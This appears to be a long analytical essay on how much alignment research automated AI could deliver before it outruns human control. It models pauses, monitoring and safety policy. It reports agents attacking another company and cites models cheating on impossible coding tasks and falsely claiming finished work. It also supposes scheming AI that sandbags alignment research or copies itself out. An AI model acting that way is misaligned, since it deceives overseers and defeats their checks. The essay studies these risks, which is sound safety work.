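The alignment window would close once AI could disempower humanity despite the safeguards in place, and neither case shows AI that can do this. The July agents attacked another company, but OpenAI could still switch off the service they ran on. This looks more like poor safeguards around manageable AI. A better-isolated test might have prevented the attack, and better monitoring should have revealed it before the victim did.

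GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to explain that way, because OpenAI had already tightened its controls and the problem was the model's behavior. In Carlsmith's terms, the July attack was mainly a failure of option control, while GPT-6.1 Astra was a failure of motivation control. The second failure is a reason to rely more on option control, even though that had just failed too. But OpenAI caught the problem in testing and held the model back, so people were still making the decisions.

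The delay in July may be the more worrying sign, as OpenAI took a week after the attack ended to find out who was responsible. In the median case of Forethought's simulation, software doubles about every 11 days once ASARA arrives, so a week would be more than half a doubling. Safeguards that are fast enough for the pace of progress in 2026 could be too slow by then, even against AI of the same ability.

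Human attention is also spread thinly. In August, Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time. An automated monitor checked each action beforehand and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 over the month. A second system flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. These safeguards operate at a large scale, but the figures can't show how many dangerous actions the monitors missed.

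Tighter safeguards can also make the strongest AI less available for alignment research. When early evidence in August suggested that a model called Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI moved it to a more secure environment. Over the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59%, and researchers used most of the freed computing power for other models. A developer can keep control this way, but its researchers may have to use weaker AI for a while.

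OpenAI warns that more capable systems can be harder to monitor and that it can't assume safety research will keep up. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily, as Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*.

### Which thresholds has AI reached?

| Opening threshold | Reached by autumn 2026? | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
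| AI can automate 20% of AI research tasks | Probably | Claude leads 26% of the work at Anthropic, by its own grading |
| Automated coding | Yes, for well-specified experiments | Agents did all the engineering in two research projects |
| Alignment research with automatic scores | Yes, on a small scale | Agents reduced ten known failures, and the gains carried over to new tests |
| Open-ended research | Not by the models tested | Reviewers clearly rejected both papers |
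| ASARA | No | People still set priorities, and no area of Anthropic's research runs without them |

The table's first row is the least certain, because it depends on a company's AI grading itself. The companies' figures also can't show whether AI has reached Greenblatt's "3x" level, at which it is as useful as making every employee work three times faster. Anthropic's engineers estimate that their gain is above that level, while the workers in METR's survey estimate that theirs is below it.

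It is also unclear how much of this AI labour goes to alignment. In one week of July, about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research went to safety work. The share was about 12% for AI-driven research, which may therefore focus more on safety than the company's research as a whole. But safety research often needs less computing power than training frontier models, and these shares don't measure the quality of the work.

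## How much alignment research fits into a window of a given length?

In Forethought's median case, three years' worth of AI progress takes seven months. If ASARA replaced a 100-person alignment team for that long, it would supply about 52,000 researcher-years of labour. That labour would produce only five to nine years' worth of progress, because the AI researchers would duplicate each other's work and share the same chips. People could use even less if they couldn't check the results quickly enough.

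### From months to research

Forethought's August 2025 paper uses a simple formula for how labour and computing power produce software progress. If alignment research responds to both in the same way, a similar formula converts the length of a window into research:

years of progress = (months / 12) × (N × s)^0.3 × v^0.5 × c^0.5 × q

The result is in years of progress at the old human team's pace. The letters stand for:

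- N: the number of AI copies that replace each human researcher
- s: alignment's share of the AI workforce, divided by its old share of the human staff
- v: how many times faster than a person each copy thinks
- c: how many times as much computing power alignment has for its experiments as before
- q: the quality of the work, which is 1 if it is as good as the human team's

The exponents are Forethought's median values for capabilities research. They are partly guesses even for that field, and the right exponents for alignment research could be quite different.

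In the example, 30 AI copies replace each of the 100 researchers, for a total of 3,000. Each copy thinks at 30 times human speed, so in seven months it does 17.5 years of thinking, and all the copies together do 52,500 years.

The extra copies and extra speed together make progress about 15 times as fast (30^0.3 × 30^0.5), so seven months produce as much progress as the human team would make in about nine years (15 × 7/12). The human team would have needed 900 researcher-years to do that. On these assumptions, it takes nearly 60 years of AI labour to replace one year of human labour.

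With Forethought's lower median speed-up of 8, the seven months are worth a little under five years.

### Which inputs matter most

Running more copies of an AI researcher speeds up research far less than proportionally. In a March 2025 paper, Forethought expects developers to be able to run orders of magnitude more automated researchers than there are leading human researchers. But replacing each person with 3,000 copies instead of 30 would make progress only four times as fast.

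What kind of research the copies do makes a much bigger difference:

| Assumption about the research | Speed-up | Progress in seven months |
|---|---|---|
| Labour and computing power matter equally, as in the example | 15 times | 9 years |
| The same, but copies duplicate much more of each other's work | 9 times | 5 years |
| The same, but copies duplicate nothing | 30 times | 18 years |
| Only labour matters | 230 times | 135 years |
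| Only labour matters, and copies duplicate nothing | 900 times | 525 years |

The last two rows are closest to conceptual research, which people are worst at judging, so the amount of research would grow most where humans could make the least use of it.

A developer can also give alignment a larger share of its resources. If alignment had four times its old share of both AI labour and computing power, it would progress three times as fast, and nine years of progress would become 27. With four times the labour but no extra computing power, it would progress only 1.5 times as fast. If alignment's share rises from 5% to 20%, capabilities research keeps 80% of the resources instead of 95%. By the same formula, it slows by only about 13%, which stretches the seven months to eight.

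The economist Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, assumes lower returns. In his model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so quadrupling the share makes learning only 1.5 times as fast. He presents his numbers as an illustration rather than an estimate, but if returns are that low, a bigger share would speed up learning much less than the formula above suggests.

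### Does the length of the window cancel out?

The nine-year figure assumes that AI speeds up alignment research more than capabilities research. Its seven-month window comes from a simulation in which AI makes software research 8 times as fast. If AI makes both kinds of research 15 times as fast, the window shrinks to about four months, and the alignment team is back to just under five years of progress.

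If AI makes alignment and capabilities research both m times as fast, the speedup does not change how much alignment progress is made for each step in capability. In any short period, alignment advances by its old pace × m × the length of the period, and capabilities advance by their old pace × m × the same length. Dividing the first by the second cancels m and the time, leaving only the ratio of the two old paces. This holds even if m changes from week to week.

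In Forethought's simulation, three years' worth of AI progress takes six years' worth of software research at the old pace. An alignment team that always speeds up by the same factor as software research would therefore also get six years' worth of progress, whether the window lasted 8 weeks or 29 months. The six years is more than the five above because the simulation speeds up a little after it starts.

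This is twice the three years of progress it would make without automation, when growing computing power accounts for half of the improvement in AI. A developer that kept adding chips would lose some of this advantage.

Alignment and capabilities research would plausibly speed up together, since much of the work is the same. *Automated AI R&D and AI Alignment* points out that many alignment tasks are typical software and machine learning engineering, such as writing and debugging complicated code, using computing power and finding good data. Alignment research could even speed up more. Carlsmith notes that alignment experiments run at computer speed, unlike those in biology, and often need less computing power than capabilities experiments.

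The speeds of AI progress and alignment research may also have common causes. If AI progresses slowly after full automation because small experiments reveal little, alignment researchers will probably learn little from them too. A long window could therefore be a sign that alignment research is also hard to speed up.

Gan makes the opposite assumption, that safety knowledge grows at a constant rate in calendar time. In his model, capabilities research speeds up and finishes in 18 months instead of the 81 it would have taken at its starting pace. Safety research makes only 18 months' worth of progress, which reduces the danger from the most capable AI about fivefold. If safety research had sped up in the same proportion, it would have made 81 months' worth of progress and reduced the danger about a thousandfold. Whether the period ends well can therefore depend on this assumption alone. Gan's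 equations allow stronger AI to make safety research more productive, but he sets that effect to zero in his calculations.

The truth is probably somewhere in between, because alignment research includes work that AI can speed up and work that it can't.

### What doesn't speed up

The clearest example is human review. Suppose a tenth of the old team's work was judgement that people won't hand over to AI, and AI does the rest 15 times as fast. The team's overall speed-up is then 1/(0.1 + 0.9/15), or about 6. If people keep only 2% of capabilities research for themselves, because automatic scores settle most questions there, it speeds up about 12 times. Alignment then gets only about half as much done for each step in capability as it would if both sped up equally. If AI became unboundedly fast, this would fall to a fifth. (The shares of 10% and 2% are invented.)

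How strict this limit is depends on whether other work can make up for scarce human judgement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* gives a general formula for the most research that unlimited AI labour could produce. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) writes it as

maximum research = L × (1 − a)^(−1/(1 − σ))

If people still have to do a tenth of the tasks and nothing can make up for a shortage of human work (an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0), research can be at most 10 times as fast. With σ = 2/3, which gives the same limits as Davidson's best guess in 2023, the limit is 1,000 times. Human review of a safety argument seems closer to the σ = 0 case, because a developer can't tell whether the argument holds by running more experiments.

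If each AI researcher-year produces one paper, the seven months would produce 52,500. If all 100 former researchers reviewed full time and spent a day on each paper, they would get through about 15,000, leaving more than two thirds unread by any human.

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) warns that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with AI progress. In Forethought's median case, a year's worth of AI progress takes two to three months at first. If a company's leaders need a month to decide whether a model is safe to use, AI makes about five months' worth of progress in the meantime. The company can either wait for each decision, which slows it down, or accept that its decisions are always out of date.

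Slow experiments are a weaker objection to the cancelling argument, because they affect both kinds of research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it takes a long time to find out whether an algorithmic improvement has made a model better. Alignment would suffer more if its most important experiments were the slowest. For example, Carlsmith says that if models start scheming during ordinary pre-training, researchers might have to test many ways of pre-training. If each test takes two months, only three can be run in a row in a seven-month window.

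Some ideas also have to come in order. Suppose ten ideas each build on the one before, and each would take a person a year to work out, followed by a month-long experiment that nobody can speed up. People would need almost 11 years for all ten. AI that thinks 30 times as fast would need 12 days of thought and a month of experiments for each idea, or 14 months in total. A seven-month window would leave time for only five ideas. Adding copies wouldn't help unless they could find a later idea without the earlier ones.

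Capabilities research has such sequences too, but it can also make a lot of progress through small, independent improvements. If alignment research depends more on a few deep ideas, it will fall behind even when AI researchers are equally good at both.

### Work that looks right and is wrong

So far, the quality factor q has been set to 1, but its true value could be much lower without anyone noticing. Four researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute argue in *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) that automated research could convince people that a dangerous AI is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research is trying to deceive them.

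They imagine a series of AI generations, each of which helps people judge whether the next one is *scheming*, or strategically pursuing a hidden goal. Some of the tasks involved have no clear standard of success, and people tend to get them wrong. For example, researchers can't put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and see what happens, so they have to use safer tests and then decide how much the results reveal about the dangerous situation.

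They also have to combine the results of many studies, which may all share the same mistake. Suppose that, before reading any research, people think there is a 50% chance that the next model is scheming. Ten papers then each halve the odds. If the papers are independent, the chance falls to about 0.1%. But suppose all ten rely on one assumption about how models work, which has a 10% chance of being wrong, and that the papers show nothing if it is. The chance of scheming is then about 5%, or 50 times as high. A thousand more papers with the same assumption would barely reduce it. (The numbers are invented, but Bowkis and colleagues use a similar example of ten papers.)

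This problem gets worse when AI does the research. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training and are likely to share the same blind spots. Training on human approval also removes only the mistakes that people notice. Other mistakes might be too strange for a reviewer to look for. For instance, an AI might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested.

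Other fields have recovered from widely shared mistakes. In the 19th century, most physicists believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Alignment researchers might not have that long. If they are wrong about whether a model is safe, they may find out only after a company has deployed it.

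Bowkis and colleagues offer suggestive evidence from current models. They cite company reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. They say that many errors of this kind are still fairly easy to catch, but *Preparing for Automated Alignment* holds that people are already not very good at catching errors in models' output. It also warns that early successes could make people complacent about handing over more of the research. None of this shows how often AI would make *undetectable* mistakes in alignment research, a rate that is hard to measure almost by definition.

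A mistake of this kind can do more harm than having no research, because it can lead a developer to deploy a model that the developer would otherwise have held back. In the formula, q would then be negative, so more research would make things worse.

### Can AI do the checking?

If AI can check alignment research reliably, checking can grow along with the research, and the length of the window matters much less. If only people can check it, the useful output depends on how many months the window lasts and how many qualified reviewers there are.

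*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that people can safely automate a task only if checking the results is practical, even if they don't understand how the AI works. They can use AI to predict the shape of a protein or find a mathematical proof, because checking the answer is much easier than producing it. The paper contrasts this with thalidomide, a drug that chemists could make before biologists could verify its long-term side effects. In alignment research, fixing a known fault in a model is relatively easy to check, since researchers can test whether the fault is gone. It is harder to check that a superintelligence will never turn against people, as it was with thalidomide's long-term effects.

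Carlsmith thinks AI could do a lot of the checking. People could break a question into smaller parts, have AI systems argue opposite sides of it, or train models to imitate careful human reviewers. To test whether these methods work, Carlsmith suggests keeping recent results in string theory out of a model's training data, then seeing whether physicists from other specialities could use the model to reproduce them. Researchers could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether AI helps people find them. Both tests are experiments, so automated researchers could run a great many of them.

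A reviewer can also examine where the work came from. Carlsmith's example is a detective who believes an alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because the suspect seems unable to invent such a good story. People might likewise trust research they can't fully check if they know enough about the AI that produced it. For example, they could train a model on easy physics problems and test it on slightly harder ones that they can still mark. Good results would be some evidence that it also does well on problems too hard for them to mark.

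In his view, human review doesn't have to delay the research either, because AI could keep working while people read the results and step in when they find a problem. But at 15 times the old pace, the AI would do seven months' worth of further work during a two-week review. That is fine if people can easily undo the work, but it becomes dangerous if a developer has already used it to train the next model.

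Bowkis and colleagues doubt that the available methods are good enough. Breaking up a difficult question can leave parts that still need difficult judgement, and current methods don't include a way to recombine the parts when the evidence overlaps. If AI is trained on easier tasks, people can't confirm that the skill carries over to harder tasks they can't judge. But Bowkis and colleagues also recommend experiments much like Carlsmith's, with problems that experts can judge and other people can't. They suggest having AI condense a large body of research into a few new studies that people have time to check properly.

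The two sides therefore agree on much of what to try next. They seem to disagree about how far success on questions experts can answer would justify trust on questions nobody can answer. Carlsmith is more optimistic partly because he aims only to check research at the level of top human experts. He is much less sure these methods would work for research far beyond that level. For example, he doubts that a large crowd of untrained people could judge new work in string theory, even with AI systems debating it for them.

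A commenter on Carlsmith's essay thinks alignment research's disadvantage may be permanent. Companies can judge capabilities by how much money their AI makes, whereas alignment depends on human judgement that could be wrong. The commenter concludes that capabilities research may be easier to automate, however hard people work on automating alignment. This is a good reason to expect a gap, but it doesn't show how large. If AI-assisted checking is good enough, a developer could close the rest of the gap by giving alignment a larger share of its resources.

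Relying on AI to check research could also weaken the human checks that remain. According to *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026), better automated checking gives people less reason to keep up their own skills. A developer could then audit as many results as before but catch fewer of the bad ones. The paper acknowledges that its evidence comes from medicine and aviation and doesn't establish that the same will happen in AI research. If it does, the damage would probably be greatest in a long window, because people would have years to get out of practice.

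### When the AI holds back

A scheming AI could deliberately speed up alignment research less than capabilities research, by working as hard as possible on capabilities and at half strength on alignment. With the median speed-up, the alignment team would then make a little over two years of progress in seven months instead of nearly five years, and the window would close just as fast.

Carlsmith says that whether AI can get away with withholding effort depends on what he calls the "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, which is roughly that people can get a model to do its best at any task whose results they can check. If the hypothesis is true, withheld effort is mainly a problem for conceptual research.

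Catching sabotage also requires stricter checks than catching honest mistakes. A manager who reviews an employee's code may catch most accidental bugs and still miss one that the employee has hidden. Carlsmith points out that physics and biology achieved their good record without facing much deliberate sabotage. Stricter checks take longer, so suspecting sabotage would reduce the amount of usable research even if the AI turned out to be honest.

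One precaution is to avoid using AI with long-term goals of its own. Carlsmith suggests that many systems could each do a limited, short-term piece of alignment research without caring about the overall result. Someone would still have to choose the pieces and combine the results, and Bowkis and colleagues consider that work among the hardest to check.

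## What would a deliberate slowdown or a spent lead buy?

If a developer paused once AI could do all of its research, each month of the pause would produce about as much alignment research as a human team would in eight months. But the leading American companies seem to be only a few months ahead of each other, and at most about a year ahead of their Chinese rivals.

Davidson's and Forethought's models leave out unusual caution, so the windows they imply apply to a world where developers don't deliberately slow down. A cautious developer could lengthen the window by *spending its lead*, which means stopping or slowing down at a chosen level of capability until the next developer catches up. With a four-month lead, it can stop for four months and still be level with its rival.

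A pause also lets a greater speed-up from AI produce more alignment research before the next step in capability, because capabilities stay fixed while AI keeps working on alignment. Without a pause, faster AI shortens the window as much as it speeds up that research.

### How many months are there to spend?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other and rarely lead Chinese models by more than six to 12 months, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. This is an insider's impression rather than a measurement. Public rankings wouldn't reliably show the size of these leads, because a model can stay on top for months while a rival has a better one that it hasn't released.

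Anthropic may already have spent part of a lead. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. He thought it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. But if Anthropic kept using and improving the model internally, it gave up a commercial advantage without gaining any time before the next threshold.

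In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for more time than any company has on its own. He believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong.

The table shows how much alignment research could be done in each of these periods. The ASARA figures are based on the assumption that alignment research speeds up 8 times, Forethought's median for software research, so seven weeks would yield about a year's worth of research. The figures for the AI of 2026 use the rough estimate of 1.6 times from the earlier productivity example.

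| Length of pause | Research at the old pace, with the AI of 2026 | Research at the old pace, with ASARA |
|---|---|---|
| Seven weeks | 11 weeks | 1 year |
| Four months | 6 months | 2.7 years |
| Six to 12 months | 10 to 19 months | 4 to 8 years |
| One to two years | 1.6 to 3.2 years | 8 to 16 years |

A company that pauses alone can spend only its lead over its closest rival. If all the American companies pause together, none falls behind another, and they can spend their shared lead over China instead. Coordination could therefore extend the possible pause from a few months to between six and 12 months.

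That is still less than Amodei's "year or two". On his figures, American companies could gain that much time only if their lead grew or China also slowed down. He supports measures that might widen the lead, including limits on China's access to advanced chips and better protection against model theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Delaying one project also gains much less time than a pause of the same length. In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic would put off pretraining its latest model by at least six weeks to improve its security and the model's alignment. But the company's other research continued. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model slightly understates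 the effect.

### When is a month worth most?

A developer can use each month of its lead only once. A month's pause yields about seven weeks' worth of research with the AI of 2026, and eight months' worth, or five times as much, with ASARA, which is also more capable.

The main argument for saving the lead until late is that going too fast is most dangerous late in an intelligence explosion, which is also when AI can help most with alignment and governance. Lifland and his colleagues make this argument in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Amodei similarly thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the alignment of the models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

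A lead of a given number of months also becomes a larger lead in capability as progress speeds up. In 2026, after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a four-month lead covers as much progress as an eight-month lead did a year earlier.

After full automation, a lead of the same length would mean a much larger gap in effective compute. At the recent pace of one order of magnitude (OOM) a year, a four-month lead gives the leader about twice its rival's effective compute. In the first four months of Forethought's median case, AI makes more than a year and a half of progress at that pace, so the same lead would give the leader nearly 40 times its rival's effective compute.

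This could give the leader a false sense of safety. A rival that seems far behind may have just automated its own research, in which case it could catch up in four months.

Waiting to pause also makes mistakes more harmful. In the median case, a leader that stops two months too late overshoots by most of a year's worth of AI progress. It may already have passed the closing threshold, and the AI it relies on during the pause may be capable of sabotaging the research. A model at that level is also more dangerous if someone steals it.

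*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* recommends adjustable measures, such as a variable tax or a cap on AI development that rises at a variable rate, because nobody knows exactly where the critical range of capability begins. A complete halt that comes too early would stop people from learning where that range is. According to the essay, stopping and restarting before AI reaches the range could also leave less time inside it.

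Lifland nevertheless wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible. He wants the pause mostly for time to negotiate an international slowdown, rather than for the research current AI could do during it. He also thinks a pause would show China that the United States is serious. If negotiation failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume development, but as slowly as possible without losing to China.

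The two positions are easier to reconcile if they concern different kinds of work. Negotiating a treaty or securing a data centre takes a lot of calendar time and doesn't require ASARA, so people should do it early. The months after full automation are better used for research that AI can speed up eightfold.

### What could make a pause worth less?

Suppose developers pause for a year just before ASARA while the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing about 3.3-fold a year. When they restart, the extra chips speed up software progress by a factor of roughly 2 to 2.6, depending on how much the additional experiments duplicate each other. Three years of progress after full automation would then take about three months instead of seven. The pause adds a year while AI is still less helpful, but it shortens the period when AI is most helpful by about four months.

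More chips would also speed up alignment research, which would offset part of the loss. But people would have half as long to review that research and decide what to do with it.

Slowing the growth of the chip stock would reduce this problem. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* projects the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people. In its model, halving the growth of computing power halves the growth in task length. The assumption that better algorithms come only from computing power makes chip limits look especially effective.

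Chips can accumulate during a pause. AI Futures Project warns that companies might also use the time to generate training data for later, and that human researchers would keep making existing models cheaper to run.

A thief who steals the leader's best model during a four-month pause could end the lead at once, instead of taking four months to catch up. If the chance of theft were 10% each month, a number chosen only for illustration, about a third of such pauses would end early. This risk supports Anthropic's decision to work on security before it trains a more valuable model.

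Rivals can also catch up by *distillation*, which means training their own model on the outputs of a better one. But AI Futures Project points out that if American companies had weaker models and algorithms, Chinese companies would have less to distil or steal. If the leader stops, a follower that relies heavily on copying might therefore take longer than four months to close a four-month lead.

### Stop, slow down or move the chips?

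A developer can use its lead to slow down over a range of capability levels instead of stopping at one. Suppose the leader goes at half speed while its rival, four months behind, follows the leader's original path at full speed. The rival catches up after eight months, and in that time the leader makes the progress it would otherwise have made in four. The leader gains four months, the same as it would from a four-month stop.

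What happens to the computing power matters more. The next table compares five ways for the leader to make the progress it would make in four months at full speed. It assumes the leader has ASARA and a four-month lead, and starts with 5% of its research chips on alignment. The chips run AI researchers as well as experiments, so progress in each field grows with its share of chips to the power of 0.8, as in the earlier formula.

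| Strategy | Time taken | Alignment research, in years at the old pace | Lead left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | 4 months | 2.7 | 4 months |
| Raise alignment's share to 20% | 4.6 months | 9 | 3.4 months |
| Half speed, with the freed chips on alignment | 8 months | 39 | None |
| Stop for four months with all chips on alignment, then full speed | 8 months | 32 | None |
| Stop for four months with the capabilities chips idle, then full speed | 8 months | 5.3 | None |

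Raising alignment's share to 20% more than triples the research and shortens the lead by little more than two weeks. This seems like the obvious first step, even for a developer that refuses to pause. Stopping completely and leaving the chips idle is a worse option, because it uses up the whole lead and produces less research, although people get twice as long to check it.

Going at half speed produces more research than stopping because each additional chip adds less to alignment research. The difference between 39 and 32 years is too small to trust, since the formula's exponents are partly guesses. Either amount is also far more research than people could check in eight months. If human review is the bottleneck, the three strategies that take eight months are much closer in value than they appear in the table.

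A full stop also lets people study one system instead of having to keep up with new ones, and it keeps capability from passing the closing threshold in the meantime. It is simpler to enforce, too. AI Futures Project suggests that a government could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The companies would still earn money, but they couldn't spend any of that computing power on alignment without an exemption for safety research.

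As a more lasting rule, AI Futures Project proposes that companies use at least 70% of their computing power for customers and 25% for safety research, with the safety share starting lower, at perhaps 5%. Companies would have to publish the safety research, with limited exceptions, so that any company disguising capabilities work as safety work would be giving it to its competitors. However, companies might keep their newest methods out of published safety experiments, which would make the results less relevant to their best models.

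To estimate the effect of the full rule, AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work helps capabilities as much as another 5% of computing power would, which gives capabilities research the equivalent of 10%. If it had previously used half of a company's chips (an invented share), the formula implies that it would become about 3.6 times slower.

### Brakes on AI that builds AI

Another approach is to restrict which models can do AI research. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that includes speed limits to prevent AI from building its successors without any human involvement. Companies couldn't use a significantly better model to improve future models' capabilities during its first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic is voluntarily trying a 14-day version that exempts alignment, security and safety research, so a new model can work on alignment for two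 weeks before it starts on capabilities.

Lifland estimates the effect of applying such waits throughout takeoff:

| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians from very wide distributions, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes the wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. The difference between the two delays is roughly the time added to the period after full automation. The 14-day wait adds about two weeks, and the longer wait adds 1.5 to three months. At a speed-up of 8, that equals about four months of alignment research for the short wait and one to two years for the long one.

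AI Futures Project suggested a stricter version in August, under which only models that finished training at least nine months earlier could help with AI research. The rule would slow progress most if takeoff were fast, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object. It would also delay the point when AI could sabotage the research or align its successor to itself. But auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count as AI research.

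A complete ban on using AI for capabilities research would add much more time. In the best-guess scenario of Davidson's 2023 model, going from partial to full automation takes about 12 years without AI's help instead of five. If the ban exempted alignment research, alignment researchers might have AI assistance for seven more years, though the model's outdated software estimate probably makes both the 12-year and five-year figures too long.

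Eth and Davidson would make the brake depend on speed. In Forethought's March 2025 paper, they suggest that companies avoid developing AI that would speed up software progress beyond a threshold, such as five times the recent pace, unless they have certain safeguards:

- Security strong enough to stop both well-resourced governments and AI that tries to copy itself out of the company.
- Alignment, containment and monitoring methods that stop misaligned AI from corrupting the development of later AI.
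- Outside oversight that the public can follow, with third parties approving high-stakes decisions.

Forethought's median estimate is that ASARA would bring an eightfold speed-up, which would cross the fivefold threshold, so the safeguards would have to be ready before full automation. To know how close they are to that point, companies would measure software progress, share the results with trusted outsiders, and test new models for their ability to automate AI research. Eth and Davidson also recommend protecting whistleblowers.

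They warn that freezing hardware wouldn't pause AI progress, since software improvements could bring another year's worth even if they then fizzled out. Anyone who plans to stop at ASARA has to restrict software research as well as chips.

In principle, a government could limit risk directly instead of limiting speed. In August, AI Futures Project called this the best system if well executed, because it would reward a company for using safer AI methods even when they are less efficient. Its example allows each of three companies about a 1% risk of existential catastrophe per month. That is far above the limit the project cites from American aviation rules, a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per hour of flight.

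The difficulty is that assessors would have to estimate such risks accurately while companies pressed them for lower numbers. By December, Lifland preferred limits on the computing power used for AI research, which don't require anyone to estimate the risk.

### Arguments for and against slowing down

Amodei thinks the extra time is now useful because current models provide so much evidence about what can go wrong. He says AI's contribution to its own development could grow faster than people's ability to control it. Yet he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from AI, and he believes people can build it safely.

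Slowing AI down would delay its benefits. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and a slowdown that postponed medical advances would cause more deaths like his. How much delay is justified depends on how much it reduces the risk. Amodei expects a year or two to reduce it a lot. Lifland thinks that getting the risk very low will take many years, even with AI's help, and that no domestic lead is long enough.

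If Lifland is right, spending a lead can reduce the danger but can't remove it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Amodei's approach to driving slightly more slowly through thick fog near the Grand Canyon when the driver ought to stop, and considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. Even if there were six more generations of AI after it began to improve itself rapidly, the waits would total only 12 weeks.

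*Same Song, New Ticker* objects that outsiders can't check Anthropic's delay, because only the company knows both the original date and the new one. A rival has little reason to slow down in return for a delay it can't verify. Amodei hopes that independent evaluators with access similar to employees' can solve this. But according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, companies have so far given evaluators less access than that, partly to protect their trade secrets.

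The same essay questions whether China is a strong reason to reject a pause. It argues that the American lead is bigger than Amodei suggests, particularly if measured by whether China could push the frontier much further by itself. It also criticizes him for not saying whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he wouldn't, his case against pausing has to rest on AI's benefits and on his belief that people can build it safely, which the essay says he doesn't justify.

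Political support was weak in September 2026, even though the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's first proposal. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins". China's Global Times called the proposal an attempt to preserve an American monopoly.

*On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about domestic restraint and more pessimistic about international agreements. But it argues that political will could change dramatically as AI transforms the world. Governments would then have some leverage, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips from a very specific supply chain. Controlling that supply could also stop chips from piling up during a pause.

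## What other problems would arrive before alignment is solved?

New biological weapons and attempts to seize power with AI would probably arrive during the alignment window, because a small group with a capable model could cause either. Problems that depend on new industry, such as deciding who owns the resources of the solar system, would mostly come later. A longer window gives people more time for alignment research, but they would also have to handle more of these other problems at the same time.

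In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that problems other than alignment would come in quick succession. They reject the "all or nothing" view that alignment is the only problem worth preparing for. On that view, misaligned AI would make every other problem irrelevant, and aligned AI would solve them all.

### A century of progress in ten years

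Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that AI research effort, measured by how many remote human researchers it would take to replace the AI, grows at least 25-fold a year. Running a model of a given ability gets about ten times cheaper each year, and the computing power developers have for running models grows about 2.5-fold, which together give 25-fold growth.

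They describe this as 600 times faster than human growth, comparing annual growth of 2,400% with 4%. Comparing doubling times gives a ratio of about 80, since AI effort doubles every two and a half months and human effort every 18 years. The 25-fold figure may also be too high. A calculation in one of their footnotes implies that training has to become four times as effective to halve the compute needed to run a model, which would cut the growth to about eightfold a year.

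Their conclusion holds even if growth is much slower than that. They think AI will probably match the combined effort of the world's roughly ten million human researchers within two decades, and perhaps much sooner. After that, AI accounts for most of the growth in research. In their conservative scenario, training runs have stopped growing for lack of electrical power and there is no software intelligence explosion, but AI research effort still grows fivefold a year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade. (They later give the conservative figure as ten billion, which doesn't match their table.) In their aggressive scenario, it grows 25-fold a year.

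To convert research into technology, they use an equation much like the one in Forethought's software model:

growth rate of technology = constant × S^0.75 × A^(−2.4)

S is research effort and A is the level of technology. The exponent 0.75 allows for duplicated work, and −2.4 for ideas getting harder to find. If research effort grows 4% a year, technology improves by 0.75 × 4% / 2.4 = 1.25% a year.

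Making a century of progress in a decade means working at ten times the usual rate for ten years. Research effort first has to jump about 21.5-fold, because 21.5^0.75 = 10. It then has to grow 40% a year to keep up with increasing difficulty, or another 29-fold over the decade. The total increase is about 620-fold, slightly less than a doubling each year. Research effort grows far more than this in the conservative scenario, which gives more than 300 years' worth of progress under the equation.

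The equation is less certain than the growth rates. Its exponents come from a period when research effort grew about 20-fold, and MacAskill and Moorhouse apply them to ten-million-fold growth.

### Could experiments and regulation prevent it?

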